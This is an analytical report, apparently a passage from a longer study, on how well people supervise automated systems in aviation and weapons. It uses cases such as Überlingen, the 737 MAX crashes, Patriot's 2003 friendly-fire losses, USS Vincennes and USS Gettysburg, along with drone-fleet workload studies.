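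If the system acts unless the supervisor vetoes, the supervisor is expected to stop 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 wrong actions and 98 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.98 right ones, or about three right actions for every wrong one. This could still be worthwhile if a wrong action is far more harmful than a missed right one, as when the target might be an airliner.

If the system needs approval for each action, almost no wrong actions get through, but about 78 of the 98 right actions expire while the supervisor is still checking. On a ship under missile attack, losing those actions could be fatal. The supervisor can avoid the delay by approving without checking, but then approval no longer stops wrong actions.

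Approval can work well when people have more time. Porat and colleagues summarise an experiment by Ruff and others in which one person controlled several simulated vehicles while searching for targets. People performed better when the automation needed their consent than under manual control or when the automation acted unless they objected. This result supports keeping a person in the loop for tasks that leave time for consent, but it provides little evidence about faster tasks.

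Richard and colleagues warn that when AI agents delegate work to one another, operators have even less time to intervene and find it harder to understand what the system is doing. They conclude that an operator's presence is not enough to show that oversight exists.

### One supervisor, many aircraft

Armed forces want one person to supervise many aircraft, which leaves less time for each. Researchers estimate how many drones one person can supervise with a measure called fan-out, which compares how long a drone can work between instructions with how long each instruction takes. If each drone needs 10 seconds of attention in every minute, one person can supervise at most six.

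That estimate assumes that no two drones need attention at once. Suppose each drone needs attention for 10 seconds in every 10 minutes, at random times. When one of five drones needs help, there is about a 7 per cent chance that another needs it at the same moment. With 15 drones, the chance is about 21 per cent. The chance would be higher in combat, where one attack could endanger several drones at once.

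The number that a person can manage depends heavily on the task, as these studies show:

| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porat and colleagues | 5 military drone operators | Monitoring the condition of drones | Coped with about 15 |
| Porat and colleagues | 10 military operators | Guarding a building, tracking a car and scanning a shore with 3 drones | 7 gave up |
| Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape* | 6 professional drone pilots | Inspecting buildings with up to 15 simulated drones | Stayed aware of the situation with 5 to 10 |

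The pilots in Xu and colleagues' study stopped following the whole fleet when it had more than about 10 drones, and mostly reacted to problems as they arose. *GURU* (2026) reports that one person supervised 100 robots in field studies for OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms of air and ground robots, but that the person's measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload.

Changes in the size of a drone swarm may also affect the people supervising it. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips had little effect on accuracy, although volunteers tended to report a higher workload after a small decrease than after no change. When the number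 rose by eight, accuracy fell. Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most of this monitoring in practice, so the study provides little evidence of how well people handle unfamiliar problems.

### Measuring pilots' trust

DARPA's ACE programme tried to measure whether pilots trusted an AI that was flying their aircraft in a dogfight while they managed the wider battle. According to DARPA, test pilots flew in L-29 training jets with cockpit sensors that recorded their physical responses. Another test in January 2023 used simulators, and the programme planned to follow it with flights in the X-62A.

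The announcement describes the method but gives no results. Physical responses are also an indirect measure of trust, because hard manoeuvres strain the body whether or not the pilot trusts the AI. Even an accurate measure of trust would mean little without a record of how well the AI performed, and the same applies to the operators' growing trust during DASH 3.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

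Good evidence supports using alerts when software can measure the fault, as when a drone leaves its route. An AI's possible misjudgments are harder to flag because the AI may be wrong without showing any doubt. The West Point experiment suggests that trained people will respond to an AI's stated confidence, but it does not show that the stated confidence will be accurate. Too many interruptions can also do harm. Porat and colleagues summarise research by Cummings and others in which an automated planner revised its plans too rapidly, which overloaded the operator and made the whole system perform worse.

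Giving each supervisor fewer vehicles to control also has experimental support, though adding people creates extra work. Porat and colleagues compared three operators sharing three drones with one operator controlling all three with extra software tools. The team missed 1 per cent of the vehicles that entered or left a building, while the single operator missed 3 per cent. But 25 per cent of the team's reports were repeats, against 8 per cent for the single operator, and the team took 13 minutes to settle into the mission, while the single operator took three and a half. With two drones, one operator with the tools did about as well as a team of two. A team is therefore most useful when its members agree beforehand who will watch what.

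Software that advises supervisors may raise their confidence more than their capacity. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators believed they could manage an average of 7.54 drones with an AI adviser, compared with 6.83 without it. They followed most of its recommendations, so bad advice might mislead them.

The evidence on training is indirect. The cadets had studied both AI and military decision-making, so the comparison cannot show whether either subject helped, or which one. To test training on failures, researchers could randomly assign crews to practise with a system that sometimes makes mistakes, then count how many wrong actions and how many right actions the crews block. If they counted only the wrong actions, crews who distrusted everything would score well.

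Approving limits in advance, such as an area where a weapon may not fire, would give people time to check their decisions. The short veto window in very fast systems favours this approach, but none of the experiments described here compared it with approving each action. A fair comparison would have to include situations that the people setting the limits had not foreseen, because a supervisor watching at the time could be most useful in those situations.

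## The service and accident record in aviation

Mid-air collisions per flight hour among jet transports fell nearly a hundredfold between 1970 and 2025, according to Katz and colleagues, even though traffic grew eightfold. At the current rate of one per 650 million hours, a collision occurs about every nine years, compared with more than one a year in 1970.

TCAS does not account for all of the fall in midair collisions, because airlines did not fit it widely until the 1990s and other protections improved over the same decades. Transponders began to give controllers each aircraft's altitude in the 1970s, and ground computers could then warn controllers of conflicts. Airspace rules also keep eastbound and westbound traffic at different altitudes. No comparable fleet flew without these protections, so researchers cannot tell from the collision rate how much each one contributed.

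Collisions are now too rare to show moderate improvements in safety. At today's rate and traffic, there is about a 32 per cent chance of no collision in ten years. If a new system halved the rate, that chance would rise to 56 per cent, so a decade without a collision would be weak evidence that the system worked.

ACAS X has no service or accident record yet. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, notes that the airliner version was not yet in operation. European regulators did not recognise its standard until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install it before then.

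### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Unlike TCAS, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 and F-35 flies the escape manoeuvre itself. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground. Singletary and colleagues explain that hard manoeuvres can leave pilots disoriented or unconscious.

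Auto GCAS uses a digital terrain map and repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if it began to recover immediately. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. The jet can lose much of its available height during the roll. In the earlier dive example, the jet descended at 100 metres per second and the guard had to act 187 metres above the floor. If the jet were also banked at 90 degrees and rolled at 90 degrees per second, levelling the wings would take a second, so the guard would have to act at about 287 metres.

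The designers gave the system three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots would switch off a system that caused accidents or interrupted low-level attacks. The system also waits until the last moment to act so that it does not impede the pilot. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override it.

In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. This is much stronger evidence than the 14 Guardrails tests, but a system that failed on average once in 560 pull-ups would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing all 1,670 without a failure.

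AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Nobody can prove that a particular pilot would have crashed without it, but these claims are fairly convincing because the system activates only when the pilot has very little time left to recover. A TCAS advisory comes earlier, when many encounters would still end safely without it.

A count of saves leaves out unnecessary pull-ups and any crashes that the system failed to prevent. It also does not show how often pilots flew into danger, so it cannot give a success rate. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these ground collisions, but the 11 saved aircraft do not confirm that estimate.

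NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a Taiwanese F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in December 2025 in a jet without the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The jet fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before another pilot's radio calls woke him. In January 2026, another Taiwanese F-16 without the system crashed into the sea. A former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the crash on the missing system, because Auto GCAS depends on the mission computer and cannot work if that computer fails.

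### Überlingen, 2002: two conflicting instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter, both equipped with TCAS, were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. The only controller handling them was working at two stations, and maintenance had disabled the conflict warning on his screen.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
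|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, and all 71 people on board die |

The Tupolev's crew noticed that the controller and TCAS contradicted each other but followed the controller, while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The two TCAS advisories were correct as a pair but could fail if only one crew obeyed. The controller did not know about the advisories because TCAS did not send them to his screen.

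German investigators concluded in 2004 that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The pilots had 36 seconds, which was enough time to manoeuvre, but they should not have had to spend it working out which instruction had priority. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, made clear that pilots must follow a collision advisory even if a controller says otherwise. Engineers also changed the rules for reversing advisories, and Airbus later developed an autopilot function that flies the advisory automatically.

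### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019: one faulty sensor

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled with its nose high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the airflow. It could push the nose down for more than nine seconds, and if the pilot countered it with the electric trim switches, it could start again five seconds later.

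On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain kept countering it. He then handed control to the first officer, and the aircraft soon dived into the sea, killing 189 people. The day before, another crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft. They switched off the electric trim, which also disabled MCAS, and landed safely with help from a third pilot in the cockpit.

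After Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, Boeing told 737 MAX pilots to use the stabilizer trim cutout switches if the automated system wrongly pushed the nose down. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did so on 10 March 2019 but still lost control.

| Approximate time before the crash | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | One sensor starts giving a reading that is far too high |
| 3 minutes 45 seconds | MCAS pushes the nose down for the first time |
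| 3 minutes 10 seconds | The crew decides to switch off the electric trim |
| 2 minutes | The first officer cannot move the tail with the manual wheel |
| 30 seconds | With electric trim apparently back on, the crew briefly trims the nose up |
| 25 seconds | MCAS pushes the nose down again |
| 0 | The aircraft crashes, and all 157 people on board die |

The engines had stayed at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. The pilots had formal authority over the aircraft throughout but could no longer physically use it.

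Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an MCAS fault within about four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. The accident crews also faced several warnings caused by the faulty sensor that had triggered MCAS.

US regulators let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing made three main changes to MCAS. The system now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It pushes the nose down only once each time the sensors detect a high angle of attack, and never so far that pilots cannot counter it by pulling back on the control column.

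### Washington, 2025: advisories blocked at low altitude

On 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines jet was about to land at Washington's Reagan National Airport when an Army Black Hawk helicopter crossed its path in the dark. The controller had approved visual separation, which meant that the helicopter's crew was responsible for seeing the jet and avoiding it. The NTSB gives this sequence:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
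|---|---|
| 26 | A computer warns the controller of a conflict |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter's crew if they see the jet, and TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic" in the jet |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but a brief press of its radio switch blocks the key words |
| 15 | The helicopter's instructor says he has the aircraft in sight, and the controller again approves visual separation |
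| 1 | The jet's pilots pull up |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 280 feet, and all 67 people on board die |

The jet's TCAS worked as designed. The "Traffic, traffic" alert only prompts pilots to look for another aircraft, and PSA trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on it alone. TCAS blocks instructions to climb or descend when a landing aircraft is below 900 feet, and the jet was at 448 feet. The NTSB thinks the pilots would probably have obeyed such an instruction, since PSA trained them to follow one even if it contradicted a controller.

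Designers set the altitude limit because aircraft waiting on the ground used to trigger false advisories in landing aircraft. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit.

The announcement left the jet's crew little time. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates that pilots need 12.5 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft, decide what to do and complete a manoeuvre. That would have left the crew about seven seconds to find the helicopter against the city lights while making a demanding turn towards the runway, and the announcement gave no indication of where to look.

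MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter at least 100 times for each of several possible changes:

| Change | Reduction in the risk of a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|
| TCAS in the jet gives instructions down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS X in the jet gives instructions down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| The helicopter has a draft version of ACAS X, and the jet's TCAS is unchanged | More than 50% |

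ACAS X with its current limits would have alerted the jet's crew eight seconds earlier, but it would not have told them to climb or descend, so an improved algorithm would not have removed the restriction that mattered most. The simulations assumed that pilots obeyed after five seconds, which is probably optimistic, judging by the Boston radar records. They covered a single encounter, so they cannot show how many needless alerts a lower limit would cause elsewhere. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, describes the existing limits as a trade-off against such alerts, and the NTSB asked the FAA to study whether lower limits would be safe.

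The NTSB treated the limits of the alerting systems as only a contributing factor. It put more weight on the FAA's decision to run a helicopter route close to a runway approach and on the FAA's reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

This danger was visible in records of close encounters, though not in accident counts. Between October 2021 and December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other roughly 15,000 times, or about 390 times a month. Many of these encounters were probably harmless, but the FAA could have used this data to find the risky ones before anyone died.

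The FAA has since removed that section of the helicopter route. In November 2026, members of Congress agreed in principle to require ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. According to *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (UA.News, 2026), the Senate's bill sets a deadline of the end of 2031, but Congress still has to pass a final version. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the rules for military aircraft are still under negotiation. The NTSB calculated that a system using ADS-B In could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and shown them where to look. Such a system gives pilots more time, but they still choose the manoeuvre.

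### Emergency autoland, 2025: automation takes over the flight

Garmin's Emergency Autoland can choose an airport, fly there and land without a pilot. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three ways to activate it. A person can press a button. It can also activate by itself after erratic flying or after an automatic emergency descent, if the pilot does not respond to its checks.

Garmin's Emergency Autoland was first used in service on 20 December 2025, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). The Air Current reports that a King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the aircraft's emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged automatically. Autoland announced "pilot incapacitation" by radio, although both pilots were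 conscious. In one message, quoted by King Air Magazine, it predicted a landing in 19 minutes. The pilots chose to leave the system on, and it landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

The FAA had certified Autoland for emergencies in which the pilot could not fly, so Garmin could meet a lower standard of reliability than airliner autoland systems do. Suppose Autoland crashed once in 1,000 emergencies. If nobody aboard could fly, a crash would otherwise be almost certain, so Autoland would cut the risk nearly a thousandfold. But if a capable crew would crash only once in 10,000 similar emergencies, switching to Autoland would make a crash ten times more likely. Garmin has not published the real figures, and one safe landing is not enough to tell which choice was safer for the King Air's crew.

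The crew could cancel Autoland at any time, but the system was not designed for pilots to supervise. It limited them to the emergency radio frequency. It also cannot abandon a landing and try again, which the flight manual does not mention. If a vehicle had driven onto the runway, the crew might have had only seconds to realise that they had to take over. Garmin says it will use what it learns from such activations to improve the system, and the FAA is investigating.

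### Authority, time and machine learning

More time did not always help. The Ethiopian crew no longer had a working control, although they had about six times as long after MCAS first pushed the nose down as the Tupolev's crew had at Überlingen after the advisory to climb. The Tupolev's crew had working controls but no clear rule about which instruction to follow. An override therefore needs testing at the speeds and in the conditions where pilots would use it, with the other alarms sounding.

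Most of the systems in this record, including TCAS, Auto GCAS, MCAS and Autoland, follow rules that engineers wrote and contain no machine learning. Their failures still matter for learned systems because many of the causes lay outside the method of choosing an action. A neural network that relied on the same faulty sensor as MCAS could have made the same mistake. A learned adviser could also contradict an air traffic controller, or have its best advice blocked by an altitude limit.

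The good record of these systems is harder to apply to combat systems. The Auto GCAS software went through years of testing before entering service, whereas engineers sometimes changed the agents on the X-62A within hours. Auto GCAS also has an easier task, because it avoids fixed terrain, while a combat system faces an opponent that moves and may try to deceive it.

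## The record of automated weapons in combat

An air defence crew must work out whose aircraft or missile is approaching before choosing a response. TCAS does not have this problem because it treats every nearby aircraft as something to avoid. In combat, firing at the wrong target or failing to fire at the right one can kill hundreds of people.

### From detection to firing

When a radar detects an object, a computer follows its position, speed and altitude as a "track". The system classifies the track by how it moves, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. It also sends a coded radio signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, an exchange called IFF (identification friend or foe), as MIT Technology Review explains. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence could mean an enemy, a broken transponder or a fault in the system that sent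 the signal. The crew adds what it knows from flight schedules and other units, then applies the rules of engagement, which set out when it may fire.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the US Army's Patriot system, describes its two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

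The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace it shares with friendly jets, so it has more chances to misidentify something. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning they handle unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably.

### Why armed forces automate the decision

Suppose a missile skims the sea at 300 metres per second and a ship's radar first detects it 25 kilometres away. It will arrive in 83 seconds. If tracking and identification take 20 seconds and the ship's own missile needs 30 seconds to reach it, the crew has 33 seconds to decide. An officer who spent seven seconds on each approval could approve shots at only four such missiles in that time. If the missile flew at 700 metres per second, it would arrive in 36 seconds, and even an instant decision would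 come too late. The ship would then depend on its close-in guns, which fire automatically and, if they opened fire at two kilometres, would have less than three seconds to hit the missile.

Holding fire can also be fatal. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the US frigate Stark, which did not fire back, and 37 sailors died. The United States then revised its rules of engagement to stress that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

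The best official interception figures for Patriot come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, and the panel judged the ninth a probable success. None of the nine caused damage or casualties. However, nine missiles are too few to rule out a fairly high failure rate. The panel also noted that these missiles were fairly slow and, unlike the Iraqi Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight.

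Patriot's record in 1991 is disputed. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, used video to argue that it had missed many of the Scuds. In the worst failure, a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Register (2004) quotes the official finding that a software fault had prevented the battery from tracking the missile. After the battery had been running for about 100 hours, its clock was off by a third of a second, so it looked for the Scud in the wrong place.

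Figures for larger attacks are harder to interpret. In April 2024, the Israeli military said that Israel and its allies had stopped 99 per cent of more than 300 Iranian drones and missiles. This figure combines slow drones with ballistic missiles, which are much harder to stop. If 100 of 300 weapons were ballistic missiles and the only three weapons to get through were ballistic missiles, 3 per cent of the ballistic missiles would have got through, three times the overall rate.

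### USS Vincennes, 1988: correct data and a wrong report

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the captain knew of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds of that time.

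The ship's Aegis combat system recorded its radar data and most of its operators' actions, so investigators could compare the data with what the crew reported.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Climbing through 6,160 feet, with a civilian IFF code | A military IFF code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 15 | About 11,000 feet, climbing | About 11,000 feet |
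| 10, when the ship fired | 12,950 feet, climbing at 385 knots | 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots |

The false F-14 identification probably came from the way the IFF equipment worked. An operator had selected the Airbus as it left Bandar Abbas, but the area his equipment was checking for IFF replies stayed on the airport for almost 90 seconds instead of moving with the aircraft. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground may have sent the reply that he attributed to the Airbus.

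Investigators could not fully explain the reports of a descent. A petty officer may have read out the decreasing distance to the aircraft, which others took for altitude, or he may have confused the two himself. Medical experts suggested that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. The captain's air warfare adviser passed on the reports without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The large screens the captain used could not show altitude.

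Some of the crew's later memories were also wrong. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the Airbus's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. Several witnesses remembered a descent, and without the recordings, investigators might have believed them.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had decided the outcome, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered repeated warnings and might have attacked from its actual altitude. At 385 knots, it would have reached the ship in about 94 seconds. The pilot was probably too busy to monitor the emergency frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft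 they were meant for.

The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis, and the case is often used to argue that the system was more reliable than the crew. But Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and an automatic rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached and ignored warnings would also have shot down the Airbus. The captain of the frigate Sides, 18 miles away, judged the aircraft harmless. He considered previous flights, the aircraft's path relative to his own ship, its lack of radar emissions and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. His judgement shows that a better assessment was possible, although he, unlike the captain who fired, was not fighting gunboats at the time.

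### Patriot, 2003: trusting a wrong classification

The Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* states that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

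The Tornado did not respond to the IFF signal, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power, although the equipment appeared to the crew to be working. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the transponder failure and found that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures. If so, those procedures allowed the crew to shoot down an allied aircraft and needed changing. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the British report also named Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement and crew training as key factors.

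Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that Patriot could not fire until someone had checked again. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed in the second case, when Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Radar interference had created a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare to fire. The batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor found the F/A-18 and hit it.

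An officer was formally in the loop, because nothing could fire without his order. But his order to ready the launchers also removed the last barrier to firing, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the crew had no clear sign that they were firing at an aircraft.

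Patriot's error rate depends heavily on what one counts. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, two out of 11, were against friendly aircraft, which is how often a decision to fire was wrong. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the danger Patriot added to an average flight was about a one in 20,500 chance of being shot down.

Even when a classifier is accurate, many of its alarms will be false if friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles. If Patriot mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 sorties would produce about four false missiles. With nine real ones, nearly a third of its warnings would be false. The Defense Science Board concluded that the largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for these conditions. It also found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had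 in many exercises, and that batteries often received little information from other units. It recommended giving operators more control.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing advised crews to operate Patriot manually. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile attack allows, and that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot would have had to stop.

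### What Hawley found about crew training

Hawley traces the 2003 losses to the Army's confidence in Patriot after 1991. The Army assumed that a more automated system needed less skilled people, so it shortened training and assigned less experienced crews. In Hawley's view, automation requires more expertise, because operators have to understand how the software reaches its conclusions to recognise a wrong one. Training before 2003 consisted largely of rote drills, which left crews, like the algorithms they supervised, prone to fail in unfamiliar situations.

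He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its official mode. This fits the F/A-18 case well. It is harder to say how much better training would have helped in the Tornado case, where the crew had a minute to decide, with a wrong classification and no IFF reply.

Hawley had warned the Army about these dangers in a 1992 paper, so he is not neutral about whether it should have listened. His early warning also makes his explanation more convincing than one devised after the accidents. He credits the Army with adding checks on decisions to fire and with teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But he wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and similar errors still occurred when tests did not follow the script.

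He does not oppose automatic firing. In an attack by many ballistic missiles, operators who distrust the system and intervene too much could let some missiles through. He advises crews to learn from experience when they can rely on the system, which is difficult because soldiers often change jobs before they become proficient.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024: an IFF fault the crew did not know about

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet survived by ejecting before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

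Yemen's Houthi forces had attacked the ships with drones and cruise missiles that night, and Gettysburg's crew took the first jet for another cruise missile. On Vincennes, Aegis had held accurate data about the airliner. On Gettysburg, several sources of information had failed or become unreliable:

- The IFF system was not working, and the crew on duty did not know.
- Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening and had been unreliable for weeks.
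- The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, restoring it only shortly before the engagements.
- The radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the Navy later found the IFF software problem on other ships. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Their display showed no IFF responses, which seemed to confirm this but was uninformative because IFF had failed. A display that clearly showed the failure might have made them more cautious.

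The two launches came within about a minute of each other. Someone on a radio circuit called, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer on watch for the strike group took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. Even an order after two minutes would have been too late to protect the second jet.

The investigators still held the captain responsible because the information he had, taken as a whole, did not justify firing. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a lack of joint training and the crew's failure to challenge the decision forcefully as causes. Gettysburg had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

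By then, the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times in little over a year, according to Air Force Times. That history helps explain why the crew expected another missile. It also shows why the Navy could not simply have told crews to hold fire whenever they were unsure.

### Ukrainian drones that finish an attack alone

Pilots steer many attack drones in Ukraine by live video sent over a radio link. Jamming often breaks the link, and hills or buildings can block it as the drone descends towards its target. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target while the link still works, and software on the drone then tracks the target's image and steers for the last part of the flight. If the link is lost, the pilot can no longer call off the attack if a civilian appears.

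Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. This is plausible because the software removes a common cause of failure, but the figures do not come from a controlled trial of similar drones attacking similar targets with and without the software. Much of what outsiders know about these drones comes from their developers and Ukrainian forces, who both benefit from a reputation for success.

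The hit rate also depends on which flights one counts. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 40 get close enough to lock on to a target, and 30 of those hit. The hit rate is 75 per cent for drones that locked on but 30 per cent for all drones launched. Comparing the 75 per cent figure with the hit rate for all manually flown drones would greatly exaggerate the benefit of the software.

In their February 2026 survey of military AI, Wood and colleagues distinguish this "last mile targeting" from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. The hit rates above are evidence only about last mile targeting. A weapon that searched for its own targets would also have to distinguish a tank from a tractor, or an enemy tank from a friendly one, and a high hit rate would be harmful if it selected the wrong targets.

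### Approval times in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and the news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. According to the report, this was often only long enough to check that the person was a man.

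The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to check that it met the legal requirements. The officers were anonymous and the military has not published records of its approvals, so outsiders cannot establish how long a typical check took. Other analysts could also have checked targets before the 20-second review, though the officers' account suggests they did little of this.

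If the officers' account is accurate, the time pressure would have come from the number of targets that the software produced and commanders wanted to strike. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 targets in an hour. A ship's crew under attack has to act before the missile arrives, but a suspected militant at home can often be watched for hours, so the military could give its officers more time by approving fewer strikes.

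### Which cases become public

Public knowledge of automated weapons comes disproportionately from their failures. When a weapon hits an airliner or a friendly jet, governments and families demand an inquiry. Routine interceptions rarely lead to a public report, and armed forces have good reason to keep the details from their enemies. The known cases can therefore show how these systems fail, but they can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

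Some failures are also more likely to become known than others. Vincennes, Patriot and Gettysburg all hit aircraft whose owners knew what they had lost. A missile that misses a friendly aircraft may leave no public record, and Hawley mentions only anecdotal reports of such close calls with Patriot in 1991. A mistaken strike on people on the ground in enemy territory may never be investigated by anyone with access to the weapon's data.

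Inquiries are not neutral, because armed forces usually investigate themselves and withhold some of what they find. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its Patriot report, and the Navy removed many of the Gettysburg report's conclusions before releasing it. Claims of success are also biased, because manufacturers want sales and governments at war want to reassure their citizens and discourage their enemies. Wood and colleagues note that journalists often repeat the marketing of Palantir, a supplier of military software, without examining it.

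Armed forces could correct some of this bias without publishing secrets by giving independent investigators the logs of every engagement, including those a crew stopped. Investigators could then calculate how often the system was wrong and how often the crew noticed. The Army had no such check on its confidence in Patriot when, after 1991, it cut the training of the crews who would have to recognise the system's mistakes.

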